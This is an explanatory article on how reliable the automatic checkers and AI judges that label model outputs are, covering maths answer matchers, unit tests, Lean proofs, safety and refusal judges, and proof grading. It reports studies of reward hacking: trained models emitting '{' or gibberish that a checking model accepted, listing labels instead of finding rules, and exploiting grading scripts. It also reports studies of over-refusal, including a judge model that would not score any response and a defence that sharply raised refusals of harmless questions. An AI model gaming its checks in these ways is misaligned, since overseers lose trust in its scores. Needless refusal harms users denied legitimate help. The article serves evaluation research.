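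An automatic checker passes a response when the extracted answer matches the answer key under the program's rules. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes, and it can't detect errors in the key.

Checkers with loose rules can accept wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested increasingly strict checkers on 120 wrong answers to mathematics problems. The loosest accepted 100 of them. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer cut that to 28, and a tighter rule for numbers cut it to 0. With only 120 answers tested, the strictest checker could still have a false positive rate of up to about 2.5%.

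Weak normalisation instead makes checkers reject correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured this without human labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Every rejection of a rewrite was therefore an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the errors in both configurations, including 93% of those in the default one. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates on real responses, but they show that a benchmark score can depend on settings that papers rarely report.

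The comparison step can also fail. One of the four checkers accepted an answer a for a key k if

|a − k| / k ≤ 0.0001

An answer that is off by one fails this test when the reference answer is 9,999 but passes when it is 10,000. In Xin's audit, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. This tolerance suits physical measurements but not counting problems.

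*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on errors on real responses. They ran three matchers on a strong open model's responses to four sets of mathematics problems and one set of general science questions. GPT-4o decided which responses truly matched the answer key. On a sample of 1,000, its agreement with two human annotators had a kappa of 0.93.

| Matcher | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics (average) | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
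|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Recall is another name for TPR, and precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. All three matchers err mainly by rejecting correct answers, such as "45°" when the key is "π/4". In general science, where answers take more varied forms, two of the three reject more than half of the correct answers. Recall in mathematics was lower on responses from stronger models, so a matcher that worked well before may need another check as models improve.

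High precision doesn't guarantee a low FPR. If π is the share of responses that are correct, then

FPR = TPR · π / (1 − π) · (1 − precision) / precision

On the hardest mathematics set, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. With those values, its FPR would be about 1% if half the responses were correct, but nearly 10% if 90% were. When few responses are wrong, accepting even a handful of them makes the FPR high.

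These figures also depend on the answer key being correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right. They had been marked wrong because either the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Unit tests

To check a program, the checker extracts the code, runs it on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. To check a repair to existing software, it applies the change and runs the project's tests. A pass shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tested. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that returns the last number passes both tests. Tests also don't check security, speed or readability unless someone has written a test for them.

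Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that models' success rates fell by up to 28.9% when researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that an extended set of tests rejected. But inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong, so the extended tests had wrongly rejected the rest.

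SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, has similar gaps. In an audit by Rajan that Gupta and Joshi summarise, an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs that would pass. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% after several. These figures are the shares of tasks in which it found a gap, not false positive rates, since a wrong repair that wasn't designed to pass might still fail. The gaps matter most in training, where a model has many attempts at finding them.

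Unit tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring an exact error message that the task description doesn't specify. Adding tests can make this worse. When language models wrote new tests to cover what a benchmark's existing tests missed, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the benchmark's reference repair. Running each proposed test before adopting it worked better. One procedure that did this fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60.

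Some loopholes are fairly easy to close. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a checker that accepted printed output passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the function's return value cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0.

### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A person or a model first translates the problem into a formal statement. Then the model being trained or evaluated writes a proof, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows. A pass establishes that the formal statement is proved, more reliably than any other label source could, but the statement may not mean the same as the original problem.

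Translation errors can be easy to miss. If a translator accidentally assumes that a natural number n is less than zero, Lean will accept a proof that n equals 7, or of any other claim, because no such n exists. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean also never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A translator who forgets this may write a statement that is easier than the original problem, or one that is false and so can't be proved.

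Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five Lean benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of the fault. These 398 are the firmest evidence, since automated scans of this kind can raise false alarms. Faults can inflate scores, as when a statement is true for trivial reasons, or deflate them, as when nobody can prove the statement. Another system in the survey uses a program to translate each answer into Lean, then tries to prove it. Its precision is 84.5%, so roughly one in six accepted answers is wrong, even though their translations all have valid proofs.

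Writing a second translation independently and having Lean prove the two equivalent is not enough to check the first, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" implies that there are infinitely many primes, because the second statement is provable anyway. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore audits the proof of equivalence. Its program reads the finished proof and requires that every part, including each branch of a proof by cases, use the first statement to reach the second. The task is hard for people too: the test set has 407 equivalent pairs and 104 that the researchers relabelled as non-equivalent on review. Even a perfect audit would miss some errors, because two translators can misread a problem in the same way, so someone who understands the subject still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

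Rejection by Lean is weaker evidence than acceptance, since it shows only that this particular proof fails, and the cause may be a small slip. Lean also cannot check a proof written only in ordinary prose.

### A rule and a judge model on the same responses

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared a rule-based matcher with a judge model on 500 responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the MATH-500 problems:

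| | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses rejected | 52 (10.4%) | 81 (16.2%) |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 0 | 168 (33.6%) |

It is tempting to subtract these percentages from 1 and get a J of 0.896 for the rule and 0.502 for the judge. That would be a mistake, because the percentages are shares of all 500 responses, while J needs shares of the correct and of the incorrect ones. If C is the number of correct responses, then

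J (rule) = 1 − 52 / C

J (judge) = 1 − 81 / C − 168 / (500 − C)

C must be between 81 and 332, because the judge rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 incorrect ones. Across that range, the rule's J is between 0.36 and 0.84, and the judge's J is never above 0.04. The same model solved 52% of MATH-500 before training, which would make C about 260, the rule's J 0.80 and the judge's J −0.01. A J of −0.01 is no better than chance, although the judge's score of 0.502 had looked moderately good.

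The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the judge. The sample records that Cai and colleagues publish suggest that Math-Verify, not people, supplied the reference verdicts. If so, some of the 168 answers marked wrong may have been correct answers that Math-Verify could not parse. But their example of a wrongful acceptance is a clear error by the judge, which approved a response that ended in a long string of empty answer boxes.

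Training results support this. Rewards from a judge model produced lower average scores than rewards from the rule for all four models they trained, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended below its starting point. The other three improved, but they all belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, and Qwen models can also improve when trained with random rewards. These results don't apply to every judge model. When Cai and colleagues trained one of the Qwen models with rewards from CompassVerifier-3B, a model built for checking answers, the trained model averaged 32.7 over six benchmarks, slightly above the 31.6 it reached with the rule.

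### Consulting a model only when the rule rejects

A matcher's rejections are often wrong but its acceptances rarely are, so it makes sense to double-check only the rejections. *TinyV* (2025) does this with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters that can overturn them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

Let t be the share of wrongly rejected responses that the model restores, and f the share of rightly rejected ones that it lets through. The combined checker then has

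TPR (hybrid) = TPR + (1 − TPR) · t

FPR (hybrid) = FPR + (1 − FPR) · f

and J changes by (1 − TPR) · t − (1 − FPR) · f. For a rule with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0, this is 0.10t − f. Cai and colleagues measured a t of 0.93 and an f of 0.03 for TinyV's model, which would raise J from 0.90 to about 0.96. If f were above 0.093, the hybrid would be worse than the rule alone, because there are so many more wrong responses for the model to let through. The requirement is much looser where the rule works badly. With Math-Verify's recall of 0.47 on general science, and an FPR near zero, the same model could let through almost half of the wrong answers and still break even.

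According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV adds 2.6 to 2.8 points to the trained model's score and 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues built a similar hybrid from Math-Verify and a general-purpose model of the same size. It raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. In general science, training with a hybrid that used a different model led to a score of 45.0 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 41.4 for the rule alone.

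Cai and colleagues had less success with TinyV. They sent it a random tenth of the rule's rejections, and three of their four models ended up with lower averages than under the rule alone. Using the same second opinions to estimate the rule's false-negative rate, ρ, worked better. Their method gives accepted responses a weight of ρ in the update and rejected ones a weight of ρ − 1. The rule accepts a correct response with probability 1 − ρ and rejects it with probability ρ, so its expected weight is

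(1 − ρ) · ρ + ρ · (ρ − 1) = 0

Wrongful rejections then cancel out on average, and the model learns by making incorrect responses less likely. This approach beat the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models.

A hybrid also inherits any exploitable error in the model it consults. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check answers, which raised both its precision and its recall on a fixed test. During training, the model being graded learned to answer with a single "{" or gibberish. The rule rejected these answers, but the checking model overturned the rejections. A checking model that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning showed no such problem in one training run. Because a fixed test can miss such errors, a developer should measure f during training as well as before it.

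### Testing whether a query class has a checker

A query class has an automatic checker only if qualified people would accept nearly all the responses that the program passes and reject nearly all those it fails. A developer can test this in four steps.

1. Decide what makes a response acceptable before looking at the program. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" has a checker if only the answer matters, but not if the response is supposed to teach a child algebra.
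2. Try to write a bad response that passes. If this is easy, the checker measures a proxy, something that usually goes along with a good response but isn't the same thing.
3. Have someone who knows the subject inspect a sample of the answer keys, tests or formal statements.
4. Run the checker on responses from the model in question, and have trusted people label some that passed and some that failed. Count crashes separately. One of Xin's checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but was right about all the others, so it needed a better parser, not better rules for comparing answers.

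*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) illustrates the fourth step. Models had to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and a program tested each one. This needed no answer key, because a counterexample is much easier to check than to find. One of the researchers reviewed 101 acceptances and 76 rejections and found two mistakes in each group. Within that sample, the TPR is 99/101, the FPR is 2/76 and J is about 0.95. A sample this size can reveal a bad checker, but it is too small to prove that a good one is nearly perfect. One of the wrongly accepted examples met the claim's conditions but didn't contradict its conclusion, the kind of gap the second step should catch.

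Proxies are most misleading when the checker works as its programmer intended. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to find a general rule behind some examples. Its checker tests only whether the examples get the right labels. One model learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks, though the checker made no mistakes about the labels. In another study, 13 leading models used software tools to complete tasks, and scripts checked the results. The models exploited a weakness in the script in 0% to 22.3% of attempts, depending on the model. Better scripts can help, and in one case they cut such exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success on the tasks.

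A proxy checker can still save work if every acceptable response has to pass it. Code that doesn't compile is unacceptable, so nobody needs to read it. The developer can trust the rejections and send the passes to a judge model or a person, which is the reverse of the TinyV arrangement.

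## Safety judgements and refusals

Nobody can write an answer key or a unit test for safety in general, so developers who need many safety labels usually get them from judge models. These judges agree with people more than 90% of the time in some studies but do little better than chance in others. The difference comes partly from which responses the researchers tested and partly from what they asked about them, because a "safe" label can answer several different questions.

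### Four questions behind one label

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets would endanger a character's life, and what the character would feel afterwards. The chatbot declines to give a number, but explains that the character might feel almost well for the first day while the drug damaged her liver, and that a friend who took her to hospital at once could probably save her.

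| Question | Answer for this response | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | Partly: it withheld the number and answered the rest | Anyone who reads the response |
| Is the content harmful? | Probably not | Someone with medical training |
| Was it right to refuse? | Disputed: a doctor might approve, while the novelist might point out that the packet gives the safe limit | People who have agreed on a standard |
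| Does the response meet the policy? | Yes on a fiction-writing service, no on a children's homework app that bars any mention of self-harm | Anyone who has the policy and understands the response |

A flat refusal would also have been harmless, but less useful to the novelist, and it might have broken the policy of a service that promises to help with dark themes. If raters record only "safe" or "unsafe", a judge and the raters may disagree simply because they assessed different things, such as harm and usefulness, and the labels won't show this.

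### Detecting refusals

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for certain words. In *SARSteer*, a study of models that take spoken questions, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that earlier researchers had used. The list includes "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "avoid", "Hello!" and "It's important to note", so a recipe that says to avoid overmixing would count as a refusal.

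Judge models do not depend on particular words to detect refusals, and they agree closely with one another on whether a model has refused. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three judge models label translations and summaries. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.98 for refusals. The judges found refusals in 6 to 7% of the outputs, so this agreement did not come from giving every output the same label. Kappa was lower, between 0.75 and 0.80, on whether the model had added a disclaimer. The judges could not consistently tell whether a model had sanitised the text, so the researchers dropped that measure. Agreement was therefore highest on what a reader can see directly in the response. However, these figures only measure agreement between models, and all three could make the same mistake.

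*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with people on a harder version of the task, which included labelling the reasons a model gave for refusing. The judge reached moderate to high agreement with human labels on 100 examples, and the researchers then used it to label 3,200 responses. If a reason appears in only five of the 100 examples, though, they are weak evidence of how well the judge recognises it.

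A model can also fail to help without refusing. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages. Models often gave no real help with unsafe prompts only because they wrote the language too badly. A label that recorded whether the user got help would count this behaviour as safe, but the behaviour would stop being safe as soon as the model's command of the language improved. Azime and colleagues tried several judges before choosing one to label 2,500 responses per model, and had people check a sample of its labels.

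### Deciding whether a refusal was right

Researchers can simplify this question by having people label the queries instead of the responses. For each scenario in their dataset, Azime and colleagues generated two safe and two unsafe prompts, and three native speakers from the country concerned labelled each one. Lin and colleagues paired each harmful question with a similar harmless one, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. Since the right behaviour is fixed in advance, a refusal detector can do the rest. Their measure is the balanced refusal rate:

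BRR = (1 + R_harm − R_safe) / 2

R_harm and R_safe are the shares of harmful and harmless queries that the model refuses. The score is the average of R_harm and 1 − R_safe, which is the formula for balanced accuracy with the model's refusals in place of a judge's flags. Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful questions and 21.6% of the harmless ones, for a score of 70.2%. One defensive instruction raised R_harm to 90.0%, but it also raised R_safe to 63.6%, so the score fell to 63.2%. A test with only harmful questions would have shown a large improvement. Both rates come from the keyword list, so neither is exact.

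Pairing works only if people agree on which queries a model should refuse, and they would probably not agree on the novelist's.

Preference data raises a similar problem, because users may be choosing between a refusal and an answer. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had already compared. A classifier with 88% accuracy separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

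| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Share won, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: won / lost / tied | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |
| Share won, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Pasch reports that ethical refusals win nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. That ratio is somewhat inflated because the AI judges declare fewer ties on every kind of response. Without ties, ethical refusals still win almost three times as often with GPT-4o as with users, while technical refusals win only slightly more often. After controlling for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of competing response, Pasch finds that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23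 with Llama 3 70B and 12 with GPT-4o.

Pasch calls this "moderation bias" but takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. The data cannot settle this because the voters are the users whose requests the model refused. They will vote against a correct refusal to help with fraud as well as a mistaken refusal to discuss a violent film, and Pasch's figures combine both kinds of request. To measure the judges' errors, someone would first have to label which requests the model should have answered.

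If the judges do overrate refusals of reasonable requests, a model trained on their verdicts could exploit the error, because refusals are among the easiest responses to learn to write. But even GPT-4o preferred the other response more often than not, so a model trained on its verdicts would probably refuse more requests than users like, though not all of them.

### Opposite errors in detecting harm

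Safety researchers use two main kinds of judge to decide whether a response is harmful. One is a dedicated classifier, which its developers have trained to give safety labels. The other is an ordinary chat model with instructions for judging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared one classifier and three chat models on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. The published rates imply 270 harmful and 326 harmless responses. With harmful responses as the positives, so that TPR is the share of them that a judge flags, the results are:

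| Judge | Harmful responses flagged, of 270 | Harmless responses flagged, of 326 | J | Reported share harmful (true share 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 0.05 | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many responses and the chat models missed too many harmful ones, so the judged harm rate for the same responses could be 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. For the classifier this gives 44%, very close to the true rate. For Qwen2.5-7B it lowers 8.4% to 7.9%, which is further from the true rate, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed.

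Gao also recommends dedicated classifiers over chat models, but this comparison is not a good basis for a general rule. The chat models were small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The classifier also had an advantage because it was tested on a dataset that its own developers had built to validate it. Other studies reached the opposite result. Azime and colleagues found that dedicated classifiers recognised unsafe prompts in African languages less well than general-purpose models did. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of adversarial prompts, adopted the general-purpose Llama-3-70B as its judge after comparing six candidates. A model's size and training languages may matter more than whether it is a dedicated classifier.

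The check in *SARSteer* shows more precisely what a false alarm can look like. Annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdict, which model had written the response or whether that model had a safety defence. They found 314 safe and 186 unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of the unsafe responses and 43 of the safe ones, so it agreed with the annotators 90.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.811 and a J of 0.85. These results are good, but in all 43 false alarms the model had refused clearly, then added something harmless on the subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could legitimately do instead. The answer to the novelist has a similar form.

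A model trained with this judge's verdicts as rewards could learn to refuse in one sentence and explain nothing. It would then score better on safety but be less useful to people with a legitimate reason for asking.

Lin and colleagues argue that their defence works better than their scores show, because the judge almost always errs by overstating harm. This would be true if false alarms were more common on the defended models than on the undefended ones. That is plausible, because a defence produces more refusals, but the published counts combine the two groups and so can't confirm it.

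### The effect of style and apologies

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a response's style changes a judge's verdict. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

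The judges made the most mistakes when responses were rewritten as stories. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original wording and 18 when they were stories. Google's ShieldGemma went from 25 misses to 35, and WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, went from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9. Bulleted lists made very little difference to any judge. With only 50 harmful responses, changes of two or three could be chance, but the HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses probably are not.

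A developer who compares two models using a judge whose verdicts depend on style may wrongly conclude that the model that writes more like a novelist is safer. A model can also learn style during training, which makes this error exploitable.

Apologies can have an even larger effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) that adding an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. That is the maximum, so the effect on a typical judge may be much smaller. Lin and colleagues' judge made the opposite mistake, flagging harmless responses even though they opened with a refusal. Because one judge may rely too much on a polite tone and another on a dangerous subject, developers have to measure which way their own judge errs.

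### Judges on responses to adversarial prompts

Schwinn and colleagues report the most pessimistic results. They used adversarial prompts to send 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Adversarial prompts are designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The StrongREJECT judge selected the responses that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of them. Paid raters who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the rest.

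StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 responses in this collection, but people judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four specialised safety judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was close to 50%. The paper reports it as 57% in one place and 53% in another, which correspond to a J of 0.14 and 0.06. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful did not solve the problem. The researchers showed this with the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. For the judge JailJudge, on responses by Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the type of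 adversarial prompt.

The paper describes 0.48 as "worse than random guessing", but the difference from 0.5 is too small to show that. The balanced set has on average about 70 harmful and 70 harmless responses for each combination of model and prompt type, so a judge that guessed at random would score between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of tests. Even with all 1,373 harmful and 1,373 harmless responses, 0.48 would fall just inside the range expected from guessing.

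Using several judges did not help much. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so calling in a person only when judges disagree would have missed those errors. When three judges all got a response wrong, the fourth was usually wrong too. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on responses that the other three had all got wrong.

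How far these results apply to other uses of judges depends mostly on how the responses were selected. People labelled only what StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out every harmless response that it had recognised as harmless. The harmless responses that remained, including many plain refusals, had all misled one judge already. In an extreme case, this kind of selection can make a good judge look useless. Suppose two judges make exactly the same mistakes on 1,000 responses, each flagging 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Both have a J of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If people label only the 135 responses that the first judge flagged, the second judge will have flagged all of them too, so its TPR and FPR on that set are both 1 and its J is 0. The real judges were not copies of StrongREJECT, but they probably respond to some of the same features.

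Human raters recorded whether the model had tried to comply, even if its instructions would never have worked. A judge looking for content that could do actual damage would therefore sometimes disagree with them for a good reason. All four judges are specialised models from 2024 or earlier. The study included no frontier general-purpose model as a judge, so it cannot show how well current ones would do.

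The results still matter for safety benchmarks, where researchers often count a model as having failed on a request if the judge flags any one of many responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and a model gives 100 harmless responses to the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

assuming that the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each reported failure rate by the judge's precision, and in one case the type of prompt with the highest reported rate ended up with the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They also propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may not carry over to new responses, since picking the highest scores raises an average even when the judges are guessing.

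The HarmBench classifier's accuracy depends strongly on the test set. It was right on 90% of Gao's responses, which came from the classifier's own validation data, and on 83% of those used by Eiras and colleagues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it agreed with experts on 78.3% of 200 adversarial cases from the work on JailbreakBench, where three experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. In Schwinn and colleagues' balanced set, its accuracy on unmodified requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote the responses. The classifier was the same in each test, except that Gao used a compressed copy, but the responses and human labels differed.

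### Judges that refuse to score

Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because sending them harmful material often led to account suspensions. Commercial models can also refuse to act as judges. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) compared how strictly companies moderate the same chatbots on their websites and through their APIs. According to a summary on Lantern, an online collection of research findings, they tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third judge, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all the same tasks. The judges only had to decide how heavily a response had been moderated, not write anything harmful.

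An AI judge that refuses to score some responses is more dangerous than one that refuses them all, because the problem is harder to notice and the judge will tend to refuse the worst responses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that a judge refuses to score 40 of the harmful ones but labels everything else correctly. If researchers drop the missing labels, they will report that 60 of 960 responses, or 6.25%, are harmful, when the true share is 10%. If their software counts a missing verdict as "safe", they will report 6%. Researchers should report the number of missing verdicts and have people label at least a sample of those responses.

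### Policies that the judge does not share

People largely agree that a response encouraging violence is unsafe, but there is no such consensus about one that recommends an investment. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their six judges were less consistent across languages on regulated advice than on violence, and that the judges also disagreed with one another about regulated advice. When asked whether the queries themselves were safe, Llama-3.3-70B called 81% of those on regulated advice and automated decisions safe, while Gemma-3-27B called 13% safe and most of the others "dual use". No judge called more than 8% of queries about violence and similar subjects safe.

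The judges also split over the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses on regulated advice and automated decisions unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges mostly labelled them safe. Haiku's labels in effect applied a policy, while the others seem to have been based on whether the content was harmful. GPT-4o-mini gave all these responses the same safety verdict in all six languages, but it had also written them, so its consistency is not reassuring. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their study measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right. Automated systems can also disagree on more obvious kinds of harm. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that the verdict on hate speech depended heavily on the system used.

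The natural remedy is to put the policy in the judge's instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of their tests used user prompts rather than model responses, though they report similar results for both. They first gave the judges an ordinary safety policy, then removed it. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.02, so the judges had not needed the policy.

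The researchers then changed the policy. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a question about where to find support. On a set of 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the new policies, but the judges changed only 5% on average. Even if all those changes were correct, the judges were wrong on about two thirds of the items where the old and new policies required different verdicts, which is worse than a coin toss. For this kind of query, a judge's labels can therefore be worse than no labels.

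Two further tests suggest that the judges could interpret the new policies but kept to the boundary they had learned in training. When Alloula and colleagues gave them an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified nearly everything correctly, but Claude models misclassified 15 to 35% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. The other test kept the wording of the modified policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have.

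Judges relied more on information that did not conflict with what they had learned. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2025, which most of the judges had not seen in training. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average and by 0.19 for Command-A. Labelled examples helped much less. On the multilingual set, correct examples raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.71, and examples with deliberately reversed labels raised it only to 0.69.

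Individual judges varied around these averages, and the study tried only a few policies. Alloula and colleagues cite a study by Weng and colleagues in which some judges did adapt to a more lenient policy, but it covered only four judges and one policy change. The judges that adapted best to a new policy were not necessarily the most accurate under the usual one, so a developer cannot choose a judge by its accuracy under the usual policy alone.

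A developer whose policy differs from the usual one should therefore test a judge mainly on cases where the two policies give different answers. If they differ on 15% of cases, a judge that applies the usual policy perfectly will still be right 85% of the time. The children's homework app would get a judge that looks accurate overall but approves the answer to the novelist.

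## Advanced mathematics

Mathematicians largely share a grading standard, unlike safety judges and people, who often disagree because they apply different ones. When two experts graded the same proof in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), most disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error. Judge models also overlook errors, and how often depends on the kind of response and who wrote it.

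Queries in advanced mathematics ask for a short final answer, a proof in ordinary language, or a formalised proof in a language such as Lean. Automatic checkers can label short answers and formalised proofs, but experts or AI judges have to label proofs in ordinary language.

Checking the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the proof. Dekoninck and colleagues had experts read the reasoning in responses that had reached the right answer to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although their final-answer scores were similar.

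### Why a written proof is hard to judge

Suppose a student has to prove that if n² is divisible by 12, then n is divisible by 6. She writes: "Since n² is divisible by 4, n is divisible by 4. Since n² is divisible by 3, n is divisible by 3. So n is divisible by 12, and therefore by 6."

The conclusion is true and the argument reads smoothly, but the first sentence is false. If n is 6, then n² is 36, which is divisible by 4, but 6 is not. A reader who already knows the result holds can easily miss the error. Another reader might see that n only needs to be even, mentally correct the step and pass the proof anyway.

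In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found judge models making both mistakes. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid step and approved it. In another, it noticed that a justification was missing, invented one and passed the proof. One prompt the researchers later tried uses the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

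Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply them together to check the result. A written proof can be harder to check because it leaves out steps that the author expects the reader to supply. When a proof contains the phrase "it is easy to see that", the judge has to decide whether the missing step is routine, false, or the main difficulty of the problem. This may require proving the step or finding a counterexample, which can be as hard as solving the original problem.

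### Questions that the judge cannot answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI judge's verdicts depend on its own ability to answer the question. Experts in business and finance helped write 160 of the 200 questions, and the other 40 came from the mathematics and reasoning categories of MT-Bench. The finance questions combine calculation with knowledge of subjects such as accounting rules. They are far from advanced mathematics, but they have definite answers.

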